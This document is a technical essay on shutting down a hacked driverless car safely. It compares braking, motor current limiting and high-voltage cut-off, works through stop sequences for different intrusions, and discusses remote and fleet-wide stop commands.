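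Real motors have similar limits. Ragazzo and colleagues designed one to the specifications of a Tesla Model 3 motor, with a 320-volt supply, and concluded that the inverter should open its switches below 6,500 rpm and short the windings above that speed. With the reference car's gearing, 6,500 rpm corresponds to 86 km/h. *Guaranteed Torque and Demagnetization Current During Active Short-Circuit Transients of PMSMs* (Olson, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) gives a limit of 5,600 rpm for a commercial 70 kW motor on a 400-volt supply, which is less than half that motor's top speed.

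The unexpected braking can be mild. If the reference car's motor sent 50 kW into the battery at 110 km/h, the car would decelerate at about 0.8 metres per second squared. On a dry, straight road the passengers might barely notice. But the force acts only on the driven wheels, and on ice it could make them slide.

Shorting the windings keeps the induced voltage inside the motor. Current circulates in the windings and turns some of the car's motion into heat. At high speed this current hardly changes, so the heat stays roughly constant, and because force is power divided by speed, the braking force is weaker the faster the car goes. Suppose the current peaks at 500 amperes and each winding has a resistance of 0.01 ohms:

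Heat = 1.5 × (500 A)² × 0.01 Ω = 3,750 W

At 110 km/h, that produces a braking force of about 120 newtons, less than a quarter of the drag from the air and tyres.

The braking is strongest just before the car stops. Welchko, Jahns and colleagues calculated in *IPM Synchronous Machine Drive Response to Symmetrical and Asymmetrical Short Circuit Faults* (2003) that the torque peaks at about 100 rpm in a 70 kW motor and 250 rpm in a 35 kW one. In the reference car, those motor speeds correspond to 1.3 and 3.3 km/h. At a standstill the magnets induce no voltage, so a shorted motor can't hold the car on a hill. With the values above, the car would creep down a 3 per cent slope at about 2 centimetres per second until the parking brake engaged.

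Shorting the motor is roughest at the start. In Welchko and colleagues' simulation of the 35 kW motor, the torque briefly reached about one and a half times its rated value, and the disturbance ended within 50 milliseconds. Olson and colleagues warn that such a jolt can harm the passengers and the driveline. The surge of current can also permanently weaken the magnets.

Ferrari, Pescetto and Pellegrino (2025) write in *Influence of PMSM Parameters on the Active Open- vs Short-Circuit Fault-Reaction Strategy* that shorting is nevertheless the standard in the car industry. They recommend opening the switches at low speed and shorting the windings at high speed. For a 400-volt motor whose inverter normally supplies up to 800 amperes, they calculated a worst-case surge of 1,774 amperes if the inverter shorts the windings regardless of speed. Shorting them only when open switches would be unsafe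 reduces that surge to 1,210 amperes.

The right shutdown state depends on the motor. Ragazzo and colleagues also examined a motor with cheaper ferrite magnets, which induce less voltage. For that motor, opening the switches was safe at every speed, while shorting the windings at 20 °C could damage the magnets at almost any speed below about 10,500 rpm.

The stop channel could cut power to the inverter's gate drivers, and this would work whatever program the motor controller was running. But it would normally leave all six switches open, which is the wrong state for the reference car above 73 km/h. To short the windings instead, the stop channel needs a powered circuit that can close three of the switches independently of the motor controller.

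### Disconnecting the battery

A fast-spinning motor can still cause damage after the contactors open and separate the battery from the inverter. If the inverter's switches are open, the motor charges the inverter's smoothing capacitor up to the induced voltage. In the reference car, that would put about 605 volts on equipment built for about 400. Plexim's *Motor Drive with Failure Modes*, a simulation guide, warns that this would damage the switches, the capacitor and everything else on the same line unless the designers had oversized them. In the motorway car, the damage could also reach the converter that charges the low-voltage battery.

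When a motor loses its battery connection while acting as a generator, the voltage can rise too quickly for the inverter's main processor to respond, so a separate logic chip usually carries out the shutdown. *Safe Turn-off Strategy for Electric Drives in Automotive Applications* (Chandran, Hennen and colleagues, 2022) studied this failure in a 90 kW induction motor, where the voltage rises by about 2 volts per microsecond, or 100 volts in 50 microseconds. The separate chip may also help against an intruder, who could reprogram the main processor without reaching the chip. An induction motor's magnetic field dies away after the shutdown, but a permanent-magnet motor keeps inducing a voltage for as long as it spins.

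At high speed, the inverter should therefore short the windings before the contactors open. Once the car has slowed, the inverter can open its switches again, which would avoid the strong braking at walking pace. *Fault shutdown control of an electric machine in a vehicle*, a patent by Bae, Berry and colleagues (2019), describes a controller that calculates the induced voltage and then makes this change.

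Cutting the power under heavy current can also damage the contactors. As the contacts separate, current continues across the gap as an arc, a channel of gas hot enough to melt metal. In a household circuit, alternating current falls to zero about 100 times a second, which gives the arc a chance to go out. A battery's direct current doesn't, so the contactor has to stretch and cool the arc until it breaks. Every opening under heavy current erodes the contacts. Melted contacts can also weld together, which keeps the circuit closed even in an emergency.

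The current that the contactors must interrupt depends on how much power the intruder has commanded. Cruising at 110 km/h takes about 16 kW, or 40 amperes at 400 volts. If the intruder has commanded 300 kW, the current is 750 amperes. An emergency cut is therefore hardest on the contactors when the motor is most dangerous. Stopping the inverter first would reduce the current, if the inverter still responds.

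In a short circuit, the battery can deliver thousands of amperes, more than many contactors can interrupt. An ordinary fuse melts quickly at such currents, but it may take seconds or minutes at a current moderately above its rating. A pyrotechnic fuse contains a small explosive charge that drives a blade through the conductor within a few milliseconds of a signal, for instance from the airbag system. Software cannot reconnect it afterwards, but a false signal immobilises the car until a workshop replaces the fuse.

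The capacitor can still give someone a dangerous shock after the battery is disconnected. Chandran and colleagues cite a UN crash rule that requires the capacitor's voltage to fall to 60 volts within 5 seconds. *Hybrid DC Bus Capacitor Discharge Strategy Using Internal Windings and External Bleeder* treats 5 seconds as the best case under the same rule and 60 seconds as the worst. Rescuers who reach a stopped car quickly can't assume that an open contactor has made it safe to touch.

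Once the contactors are open, nothing recharges the low-voltage battery. If it stores 0.6 kilowatt-hours and the computers, steering and brakes draw 1.5 kilowatts, they could run for at most 24 minutes. That is more than enough time to reach the shoulder, but the battery might not keep the hazard lights on until a recovery vehicle arrives.

### Losing the low-voltage supply

If the motorway car loses all its low-voltage power, the driving computer shuts down while it is planning the stop. The cameras, radar and lidar stop working too, and the car can't call its operations centre.

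In a car with a steering wheel, the driver could still turn the front wheels, with more effort. In the motorway car, only the steering motor can turn them. Once that motor loses power, the front wheels tend to straighten. On the gentle bend considered earlier, with a radius of 1,000 metres, part of the car would then cross the lane line in about 1.3 seconds.

The brakes fail at the same time, and the electric parking brake stays released. If the car hit nothing, it could coast for 2.8 km. Beyerer and colleagues designed their pressurised-fluid brake for this failure.

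Other drivers would get no warning because the hazard lights and brake lights would be dark. Electric door latches would stop working, so passengers would need a mechanical release and have to find it, perhaps at night in a lane with moving traffic. Rescuers would need a way to open the doors from outside.

Removing the low-voltage supply usually cuts the high-voltage side as well. Contactors need a small current to stay closed, and springs open them when that current stops. Without control power, the inverter's switches also open, unless the inverter has its own emergency supply. At 110 km/h, having both the switches and the contactors open would put 605 volts on the reference car's high-voltage line.

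A second low-voltage supply protects the car if a fuse blows or a cable breaks, but it offers less protection against an intruder if one power-management unit can switch off both supplies. While the car is moving, that unit should ignore any network message that would cut power to the brakes or steering. Cutting power to a single computer, as in Fu and colleagues' design, is much less dangerous because another computer can still steer and brake.

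### The General Motors ignition switch

An unexpected loss of power can be dangerous even with a driver at the wheel, as a defect in ordinary cars showed. General Motors fitted several small models with ignition switches that turned too easily and could slip out of the "Run" position on the road, shutting off the engine. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the driver also lost power assistance for the steering and brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

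The defect led to a recall of about 2.6 million cars, according to Fortune (2015). The U.S. Department of Justice's September 2015 statement on the case, *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, reports that GM admitted failing to disclose the defect to its customers and the regulator, and agreed to forfeit $900 million.

Counts of the deaths vary widely. GM initially counted 13, and federal prosecutors counted 15 or more, Courthouse News reported. The final report of GM's compensation fund lists 399 eligible claims out of 4,343, for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015).

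Investigators did not prove that the switch caused every death in the fund's total. According to Autoblog (2015), the fund's lawyers did no technical evaluations, and 61 per cent of the eligible claims involved another possible factor, such as drink-driving or an unfastened seat belt. The total also combines people who died because the car became hard to control with those who died because an airbag didn't inflate. It doesn't show how often a switch slipped and the driver stopped safely.

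GM's drivers still had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, though both were heavy. Passengers in the driverless car on the motorway would have neither, so losing the low-voltage supply would probably be more dangerous for them. Deliberately cutting the high-voltage supply should be less dangerous than the GM defect, because the steering, brakes and airbags keep their power. The car can also turn on its hazard lights before the cut, which GM's drivers could not do because they had no warning.

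### Cut-off relays on research vehicles

Builders of experimental self-driving vehicles have long used relays as a last resort. Their designs differ in important ways, especially in what the relay disconnects and what happens when a signal is lost.

Students at ETH Zurich converted the eRod, a 500 kg electric car, to drive itself at up to about 35 km/h. *Autonomous Electric Race Car Design* (Funk, Alatur and colleagues, 2017) describes an emergency button beside the driver's seat that physically cuts the power to every actuator, so the driver can steer and brake by hand. If the car's 12-volt system fails, extra batteries keep the self-driving equipment running for about 15 minutes. When the computer triggers an emergency stop, it keeps steering, because the team judged this usually safer than letting the car run straight or steer at random.

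The team reported no accidents in 1,000 km of testing, but they found that the driver could best stop the system by turning the steering wheel, which triggered an emergency stop. The eRod's record is therefore better evidence for having an alert driver than for cutting the power.

AutoRally, a 22 kg model truck from Georgia Tech, has a relay that opens if the robot loses power or the radio signal from its operator fails. The relay disconnects only the throttle signal, so it would not stop the motor if the speed controller ignored the missing input. Goldfain, Drews and colleagues state in *AutoRally* (2018) that the truck has no true emergency stop to cut the actuators' power, because the equipment would be too large and expensive and would use too much power.

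The first OpenPodcar, a converted mobility scooter, shows why a missing signal isn't automatically safe. The scooter's speed controller treats a middle voltage as "stop" and zero volts as very fast reverse, so a broken wire could send it backwards. Camara, Waltham and colleagues (2023), in *OpenPodcar*, addressed this with a dead man's handle. An experimenter must keep pressing it to hold a relay closed, and releasing it cuts the battery supply. The vehicle also has a heartbeat, a regular signal confirming that the software is running. If no valid command arrives within 0.1 seconds, a small control board shuts the motors down.

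Its successor drops the troublesome speed controller. *OpenPodcar2* (Soni, Waltham and colleagues, 2026) describes a handle whose relay cuts the drive motor's power without using software. Cutting the power also applies the motor's electromagnetic brake, which engages when it receives no current. A separate emergency stop can halt the vehicle more gracefully while its electronics still work.

These designs suit slow vehicles under close supervision. OpenPodcar2 travels at up to 15 km/h, and if its brake slowed it at 3 metres per second squared, it would stop in about 3 metres. At 110 km/h, a brake that clamped the driven wheels whenever the power failed could lock them and spin the car. A dead man's handle also needs someone to hold it, so a passenger who fell asleep in the motorway car would stop it.

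Stopping when a radio signal disappears is equally hard to transfer to a motorway, because mobile coverage can fail in a tunnel and an attacker could jam the signal without breaking into anything. A heartbeat, a regular signal sent between units inside the car, doesn't need a radio link. But an intruder who controls the sending unit can keep the signal going, as with the timer in *ZeloS*.

### What an open circuit can guarantee

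The main argument for a hard cut is that a motor without power can't drive the car, whatever the software commands. The stop channel therefore doesn't have to determine which messages are genuine or whether the motor controller is still running the manufacturer's program.

If the driving computer controls the coil of the relay that opens the power circuit, an intruder in that computer can keep the relay closed or close it again later. The stop channel therefore needs its own wire to the coil, and the relay should stay open until a technician resets it. Because the relay's contacts can weld shut, the channel should also measure whether the voltage is gone.

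Like capping the current, cutting the high-voltage supply does not stop an intruder from controlling the steering or brakes. Cutting power to the steering and brakes as well would shut the intruder out, but it would leave nothing to keep the car in its lane.

The main drawback is that the car may no longer be able to reach a safe place to stop. If only the high-voltage supply is cut, the car can still coast, and how far depends on its speed and the slope. The reference car can easily coast to the shoulder from 110 km/h on a level road. From 40 km/h in slow traffic, it can coast about 570 metres on the level but only about 150 metres up a 3 per cent slope. If no gap opens in the next lane before the car runs out of speed, it stops in its own lane and can't move again, even to let an ambulance through. The Jeep that lost its drive on a highway was in danger from the traffic behind it, even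 with a driver at the wheel.

Cutting the low-voltage supply to a self-driving car on a motorway disables its sensors and steering, so it cannot control where it stops. This is hard to justify while the car is moving, even if an intruder has reached its controls, unless a mechanical brake can stop it within its lane. Once the car is stationary with its parking brake on, opening the high-voltage contactors has little downside and prevents the intruder from driving it away. The low-voltage supply should still stay on to power the hazard lights and doors.

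## Choosing between braking, current limiting and power cut-off

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* describes them in terms equivalent to these:

- In a category 0 stop, the actuators lose power immediately, and nothing controls how the machine comes to rest.
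- In a category 1 stop, the controller keeps the actuators powered until the machine has stopped, and then cuts the power.
- In a category 2 stop, the controller stops the machine and leaves the power on.

A self-driving car waiting at a red light has made the equivalent of a category 2 stop. According to the manufacturer wenglor's guide *Stop Category*, engineers may use categories 0 and 1, but not category 2, when there is danger. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains that a risk assessment of each machine determines which stops it needs.

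A category 0 stop often suits a machine bolted to the floor. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists it among the stops its robots can make. The machine can keep moving for a while without power, but only within its own reach. Schneider Electric's *Definitions BDDA250D* therefore tells users to keep everyone out of the working area until the machine has coasted to rest. For the reference car, the area to keep clear would be 2.8 km of motorway.

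A moving car usually needs a category 1 stop, which keeps the brakes, steering and sensors powered until the car is stationary and only then disconnects the motor's supply. The car should measure whether it has stopped rather than rely on a timer. An 8-second timer would be long enough for a stop at 4 metres per second squared, but if a slippery road allowed only 3, the reference car would still be travelling at 24 km/h when the timer ran out. The standard covers machines, not road vehicles, so its categories apply to cars only by analogy.

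### The three methods compared

The table assumes a level road and a starting speed of 110 km/h. "Power cut-off" here means cutting only the motor's high-voltage supply.

| | Braking | Current limiting | Power cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to standstill | 117 m in a gentle stop, 58 m in a hard one | 2.8 km with no current; with a 10 kW cap the car never stops | 2.8 km |
| Control over the stopping place | Good if the steering works | Good if the steering and brakes work, and the car can still reach an exit | Only places within coasting distance, and the car can't move again |
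| Parts that must be trustworthy | Brake unit, actuators and their supply | The unit or circuit that enforces the cap | The relay and its control wire, plus a circuit to short the motor windings at high speed |
| Harm if the alarm was false | A collision from behind, or a needless stop in traffic | Usually a short delay | A car stranded until a technician resets it |
| How an intruder could misuse it | Brake hard in front of a lorry, or brake one side to turn the car | Slow the car to a crawl in fast traffic | Strand the car in a traffic lane |

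Only braking removes most of the car's kinetic energy within seconds, so any stop from motorway speed has to include it. Limiting or cutting the motor's power prevents an intruder from adding more energy.

Braking can also do the most harm after a false alarm. *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023) describes a crash at a driverless race in Las Vegas that began when a car's radar reported a stationary obstacle that did not exist. The planner reacted with a series of abrupt manoeuvres, and the car's heading drifted more than 6 degrees from the planned path. This triggered an automatic safety check that braked hard at over 200 km/h, on tyres too cold to grip well. The car spun and hit the edge of the track. The team concluded that it might limit hard braking to low speeds and to cases where the car isn't following its control commands.

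Cars on most motorways travel well below that speed, and a road car with working anti-lock brakes should be less likely to spin. But a false sensor reading led the safety check to cause the crash it was meant to prevent, and an intruder could also deceive such a sensor.

### Which part the intruder has reached

The nearest published parallel to choosing a stopping method based on which part is compromised also comes from racing. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes a full-size driverless race car whose stopping method depends on which of its programs still work. Normally, a dedicated program sends the speed controller a request to stop the car. If that program has crashed, a monitor sends the request instead. If the speed controller has crashed too, the monitor sends a moderate braking command directly to the program that communicates with the actuators. If that program has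 also failed, the only option left is for race officials or the team to shut off the engine.

Harder and colleagues had too little track time to test every module thoroughly, and their design handles faults, not intruders. The monitor detects a crashed program when its heartbeat signal stops, but an intruder could keep that signal going. In a hacked car, the choice between braking, current limiting and power cut-off therefore has to depend on what the intruder could control, even if every part appears to be running.

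An intruder who has reached only the telematics unit, which connects the car to the mobile network, can't yet command anything that moves the car. All three methods still work, and so does the driving system. The car should disconnect the unit first, then cap its motor power as a precaution and drive to the next exit. If it braked in its lane first, it might stand in traffic for 20 minutes unnecessarily.

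An intruder who controls the driving computer can send correctly authenticated requests for full power or a sharp turn. Braking, current limiting and power cut-off then remain available only through the stop channel. That channel should take over the steering and brakes before it shuts out the driving computer, for example by cutting the computer's power. In the opposite order, nothing would steer the car between the two steps, and it would travel 15 metres in a half-second gap. The channel should also remove the motor's torque before it attempts a gentle stop, because full motor power would otherwise overcome gentle braking.

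If the intruder has reached the in-vehicle network, every method that relies on network messages becomes unreliable, including a request for a lower current cap. The car can still use anything with its own wire, such as a hardware torque shut-off or the stop channel's direct line to the brakes. The brake and steering units should start accepting commands from that line before they stop accepting them from the shared network, or they will receive no commands. If the car first requested a stop over a flooded network, it would lose time waiting for a reply.

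A hacked brake control unit is the main exception to removing torque first, because the motor may be one of the few things that can still slow the car. The best remaining way to stop is with a second brake unit. *CyFence* (2025) describes a defence for industrial and vehicle controllers that switches to a second controller when it detects an attack. In its simulation, a vehicle braked from 126 to 18 km/h while an attacker altered a target value in its anti-lock controller. One false value made little difference, but another lengthened the braking by about 27 metres and 1.5 seconds. The attacker had not altered the second controller in this test, but an intruder might be able to alter both if they ran the same software.

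Without a second brake unit, the car could use regenerative braking. If the battery accepts 100 kW and the car limits its deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the reference car would stop in roughly 200 metres, ignoring drag and assuming another brake finishes the stop at walking pace. Regenerative braking wouldn't work if the car had already opened the contactors. The parking brake would help whether or not the contactors were open, provided it doesn't depend on the hacked unit.

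An intruder in the inverter can command full power and ignore any limit sent as a message. The friction brakes, the contactors and a separate hardware shutdown still work. The stop channel should trigger the hardware shutdown and the brakes together. The shutdown takes effect within about 50 milliseconds, before most brakes reach full force. The brake unit should also stop relying on regenerative braking, which the intruder could withdraw. Opening the contactors first could damage the electronics, and braking without the shutdown could make the stop much longer.

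### A default sequence

A detector may not identify the compromised part, and an intruder may hold several. The car therefore needs a default order that works reasonably well in most cases:

1. Cut the link to the outside.
2. Take the motor torque to zero by a path the intruder does not control.
3. Brake while steering.
4. Apply the parking brake.
5. Disconnect the motor's high-voltage supply.
6. Keep the low-voltage supply on until everyone is out.

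Keeping the brakes and steering powered until the car stops, then disconnecting the motor, follows the pattern of a category 1 stop. The rest of the order is based on engineering reasoning and partial evidence. Wasif and colleagues found that most research treats detecting intrusions separately from controlling the car, so few experiments could test a complete sequence.

Cutting the outside link comes first because it has few drawbacks and prevents a distant intruder from watching the car's reaction and adapting to it. The Jeep case supports this step, since Sprint ended the long-distance attack, even on unrepaired cars, by blocking a single port. But disconnecting does not remove a malicious program already in the car, so the car must start the next step without waiting to see whether disconnecting worked. Disconnecting also cuts off contact with the operations centre, so the car should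 send its position and the reason for the stop just beforehand.

The second step keeps the motor from working against the brakes. American investigators examined that problem after Toyota recalled nearly eight million cars for accelerator pedals that could stick or become trapped. WardsAuto reported their finding that the brakes worked even at full throttle, but that pumping the brake pedal used up the vacuum that assists it. In one demonstration, a 2005 Camry travelling at up to 48 km/h slowed at about 2.5 metres per second squared when the driver pressed the brake pedal with 112 pounds (about 500 newtons) of force. The US Department of Transportation (2011) announced plans to require brake override systems, which give the brake priority over the accelerator, in all passenger vehicles.

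The test figures don't apply to the motorway car because it has no pedal and needs no vacuum, but the drive should still be removed before braking, for the same reason. Without drive, the car could coast to the shoulder. After the two lane changes it would be travelling at about 98 km/h on a level road, or 83 km/h on a 3 per cent climb.

In the third step, the car should steer and watch the road while it brakes, if the stop channel can do both. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier simulations in which a remotely driven vehicle lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line while another vehicle followed. After trying different braking rates and reaction times, they judged this response unsafe under their assumptions. They also cite British guidance that a straight-line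 stop is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations.

Fu and colleagues likewise use a blind stop only when their system can no longer manage a detour or a comfortable stop. Their model assumes that the car is safe as soon as the blind stop begins, so their proof does not cover the seconds before the car is stationary.

Sources also disagree over which system should perform the manoeuvre. ISO's standard for minimal risk manoeuvres makes it a function of the driving system and excludes a dedicated system, while Brettin and colleagues propose a dedicated one. They are concerned with lost connections, but the case for a separate system is stronger after an intrusion, because the driving system itself may be compromised.

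Once the car has stopped, the parking brake has to hold it. Applying the brake uses low-voltage power, so the car must apply it before anything puts that supply at risk. The car can then open the contactors, with almost no current flowing, so that the intruder can't drive it away.

The low-voltage supply stays on for the hazard lights, the doors and any emergency call. *Autonomous Formula Racecar* (2020) describes a driverless racing car with a similar separation between low-voltage and high-voltage supplies. Its two emergency brake actuators have their own low-voltage supplies, so they still work after the high-voltage supply shuts down. If the first actuator doesn't build up enough pressure to lock the wheels, the second takes over. This design supports keeping the two supplies separate, but it doesn't show how long a passenger car should keep its low-voltage supply on.

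An intruder who knows a fixed sequence could try to interfere between steps. Hamad and colleagues tried to avoid such predictability in REACT. Some orders are dangerous, so randomizing the steps would be a poor remedy. It is safer to protect the path for each step and to disconnect the motor only after the car has checked where it has stopped.

### Hard cases

The following cases test the sequence by calculation, not by experiment.

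In a tunnel, smoke from a collision could trap people, and rescuers may take longer to arrive. If the exit is 1 km away on a level road, the reference car can remove its motor torque and still coast out, leaving the tunnel after about 38 seconds at 79 km/h. Coasting out is sensible if the intruder has reached only the telematics unit. If the intruder may soon control the steering, 38 seconds is too long, and the car should stop in its lane.

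A level crossing can make the usual gentle braking the worst choice. Suppose the reference car, 5 metres long, is travelling at 80 km/h on a country road and starts braking 50 metres before a crossing that is 10 metres wide. At 4 metres per second squared, its front stops after 62 metres, with its rear still on the crossing. At 6 metres per second squared, it stops after 41 metres, short of the crossing, and at 3.5 it stops after 71 metres, just beyond it.

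The emergency planner designed by Duerr and colleagues adds a penalty for stopping in places such as railway tracks. It depends on a correct map, so the stop channel would need its own record of crossings that the intruder can't access. If the car still stops on the tracks, it should delay the last steps of the sequence. The stop channel could allow just enough motor power for the car to crawl clear. If that isn't safe, the passengers need to get out at once, which is another reason to keep the doors powered.

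On a steep descent, removing the motor's torque does not slow the car. On an 8 per cent slope, gravity pulls the reference car forwards with about 1,570 newtons, and without power or brakes it would speed up from 110 km/h at about 0.5 metres per second squared. A gentle stop needs about a fifth more braking force than on a level road. If the motor was braking the car regeneratively, the friction brakes have to replace that force immediately. If the friction brakes are compromised but the inverter is not, the car should keep regenerating. At 100 kW, regeneration alone would initially slow it at about 1.1 metres per second squared.

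When an intruder aims the car at a crowd, stopping quickly matters more than stopping in a good place. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the nearest person is 30 metres away. If the intruder applies the motor's full force of 12 kN, the car reaches the crowd at about 85 km/h. If the stop channel removes the torque but doesn't brake, the car arrives at 49 km/h. If braking starts after half a second, gentle braking reduces the impact speed to about 10 km/h, while hard braking stops the car 11 metres short. The stop channel should therefore brake as hard as the tyres allow, even if a vehicle behind might hit the car. It should steer away only if its own sensors show a clear path.

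If an intruder controls both the brakes and the steering, the car has no good option unless it has another brake. The stop channel should still remove the motor's torque so that the intruder cannot add speed. It should then apply a parking brake that has its own control unit, gently enough to keep the rear wheels turning, or use regenerative braking if the inverter is sound. A backup that can override the hacked steering unit would help even more than a backup brake, because without it the intruder could turn the car while it slows.

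If none of these is available, the stop channel must either leave the low-voltage supply on or cut it as well, which would shut the intruder out but leave nobody in control. The pressurised-fluid brake described earlier would change this choice, because cutting the power would also start braking the car. However, Duerr and colleagues assume a steering lock, which would hold the wheels at whatever angle the intruder had last chosen and could leave the car on a dangerous curve.

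### When an immediate cut is better

A category 0 stop is the better choice when the car's next movement is more dangerous than losing control over where it stops. For example, if the car has already stopped and a person may be underneath, it should remove the motor's torque immediately and apply the parking brake. Driving to the shoulder, as the Cruise car did after its collision, could injure the person further.

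Cutting power immediately can also be right at speed if the intruder is commanding full power and the inverter does not respond to the hardware shutdown. The car should then open the contactors while it brakes, but it must not delay braking until they open, because the cut may fail. The cut may also damage the inverter, but that is much better than letting the car accelerate towards people.

The case for cutting power is clearest for small, slow vehicles, because they stop within a few metres and give up little control over where they stop. An experimenter holds OpenPodcar2's cut-off handle while sitting in the vehicle or walking some distance away, connected to it by a wire. Soni and colleagues designed the vehicle's safeguards to meet a British university's requirements for testing among the public on its campus.

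## Stopping cars by remote command, one at a time or as a fleet

The company that runs a fleet may detect an attack before most of its cars do. If 40 cars in one city report the same unexplained steering command, the company has good reason to stop the others before anything happens to them. To do that, it needs a remote stop command, which an intruder could also use to stop every car at once.

### Four kinds of remote control

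A United Kingdom paper dated 5 October 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs divides remote support for driverless cars into four categories. Remote termination disables the automated driving features until someone withdraws the command. In remote fleet management, staff observe the cars but don't drive them. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information while the driving system continues to drive. In remote driving, a person drives the car from somewhere else. The table adds what an intruder could gain from each category and how losing the connection would affect it.

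| Remote role | Who drives | What an intruder could do with it | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | Nobody, once the car has stopped | Stop cars and keep them stopped | The command doesn't arrive |
| Fleet management | The driving system | Follow the cars and their passengers | The company loses sight of the car |
| Assistance | The driving system | Give false advice about a situation the car can't judge | The car has to manage alone or stop |
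| Driving | A remote person | Steer, accelerate and brake | Nobody is driving unless the car takes over |

Draft UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. Under proposed guidance, two of the undefined terms, "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", both refer to cases where a driving system needs help with a decision but still does all the driving, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The United Kingdom wants governments to agree on the four categories first. They might then add requirements for what a car must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

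The British paper on stopped states described earlier treats remote termination as one reason for a stop, which implies that the car stops first and disables its driving features afterwards. Disabling them immediately, as the term literally suggests, would be dangerous in a moving driverless car, because nobody would be driving the motorway car if its features switched off at 110 km/h.

The British description defines termination by its effect and doesn't specify who may order it. A manufacturer might want to use it after finding a software defect, a fleet operator during an attack, and the police against a single dangerous car. Existing rules give people outside the car various powers over it. In the EU, a remote operator may request a stop. According to DGITM (2024), the French transport ministry's directorate, France requires remote operators to hold a driving licence for the type of vehicle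 and has a separate supervisor check that they follow the procedures. In California, the police may need to direct a driverless lorry onto a detour outside the conditions it was designed for, and California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) notes that the lorry may then have to enter a minimal risk condition.

### A remote stop, step by step

Suppose the company learns that someone has sent the motorway car a false software update. A member of staff selects the car and requests a stop. A signing device, a sealed computer that holds the secret key, then signs the command. The signature should cover the car's identity, so that an intruder who records the command can't use it to stop other cars in the fleet, and an expiry time, so that they can't reuse it a month later.

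The command travels over the mobile network. A delay of a second matters little if the company has already spent several minutes investigating.

The car then has to check the command. If the driving computer does this, an intruder in that computer can discard the command. The stop channel would be a better place for the check, but it is safest with no outside connection. One compromise is a small separate receiver that verifies the command's signature and then switches on a single wire to the stop channel. An intruder who took over the receiver could stop the car, but could not send the stop channel any other instruction or change its software.

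The command should order a stop without specifying how hard to brake or where to stop, because the car's sensors can detect traffic that the company's staff may not be able to see. This also limits what an attacker can do with a forged command. If the driving system is sound, the car can drive to the hard shoulder; otherwise, the stop channel brakes and keeps the car in its lane.

Finally, the car reports that it is stationary, with the parking brake on and the driving features disabled. An intruder who controls the driving computer could send a false report while the car is still moving, so the stop channel should sign its own report, based on its own wheel-speed reading. If no report arrives, the company should assume that the stop has failed and call the police.

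With OnStar's slowdown service, a police officer watches the car. A fleet operator will seldom have an officer watching, but it could compare the car's reported position with the mobile network's estimate.

### When the link is jammed or lost

An attacker can jam the link by transmitting noise on the frequencies the car uses. If the car ignores a lost link and drives on, jamming blocks the stop command. If the car stops whenever it loses the link, a jammer can stop every car within range without breaking into any of them.

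A time limit alone doesn't solve this. If the motorway car had to stop after 60 seconds without a signal, it would start braking 1.8 km into a tunnel with no coverage. If it kept driving, it would leave a 3 km tunnel after 98 seconds. A more sensible rule would let the car continue on its own sensors, avoid roads where it might need help, and end the trip at the next suitable place if the link didn't return.

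The approval draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed on 16 June 2026, takes a similar approach. If communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the driving system must respond reasonably using its own equipment, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026).

A lost link is most dangerous during remote driving. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that reaches roadworks it can't handle and calls a remote driver. If the link fails partway through, the usual backup is the car's own driving system, which can't drive there. Redundant radio links reduce the risk but can't remove it, because the manufacturer doesn't control the mobile masts or how many people are using them.

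Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the link. A dedicated system for this could be simpler than a full driving system, because it would only have to get the car out of the roadworks or stop it safely among them. The safety case would rest on that system, so engineers would not have to prove that the radio link is almost perfectly reliable.

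Other researchers they cite propose keeping a corridor ahead of the vehicle free of obstacles, so that it can brake there if the link fails. The corridor must be longer at higher speeds. If a car takes half a second to notice the loss and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 132 metres from 110 km/h. An empty corridor also doesn't prevent the driver behind from hitting the braking car.

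Their proposal would rule out remote driving anywhere the car can't stop itself safely, even though companies often present remote driving as a way to take cars through places that the driving system can't manage. Brettin and colleagues accept this limit, though they suggest studying exceptions for emergencies such as natural disasters. They illustrate the idea with a worked example but have not tested it on a vehicle. The rule would help against jamming, because if an attacker cut the link, the car would make a planned stop instead of being left without a driver. But the car would still be vulnerable if the intruder had already reached the dedicated system.

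### A command that can stop every car

A manufacturer may be able to stop its vehicles remotely even if it never built a stop command. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested a new electric bus made by Yutong of China and an older one made by VDL of the Netherlands inside a mountain, to shield them from outside signals. Yutong could update and diagnose its bus over the mobile network, and this access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

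Ruter's findings concern Yutong's access to the buses. It did not report that Yutong had ever stopped one this way or had any hostile intent. Any company that can replace the software controlling a vehicle's power could stop the vehicle the same way, so a stop command adds less danger than it seems to in a fleet that already accepts remote updates. However, an intruder who breaks into the company's servers could misuse a ready-made stop command much more easily than an update service, which requires writing malicious software that works in the car.

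Ruter planned firewalls, stricter security requirements for future purchases, and a delay on incoming signals so that it could inspect updates before they reached the buses. A delay of several hours is reasonable for an update but would make an emergency stop useless, so a stop command needs other safeguards.

A fleet-wide stop could require approval from two people, each with their own signing device. The cars themselves should check for both signatures, because an intruder in the company's server could switch off a rule that only the server enforced. The French separation between operator and supervisor could provide the two roles. For a single car in immediate danger, one signature is probably enough. The reference car would travel 1.8 km if the second person took a minute to respond, and a mistaken or malicious stop would affect only that car.

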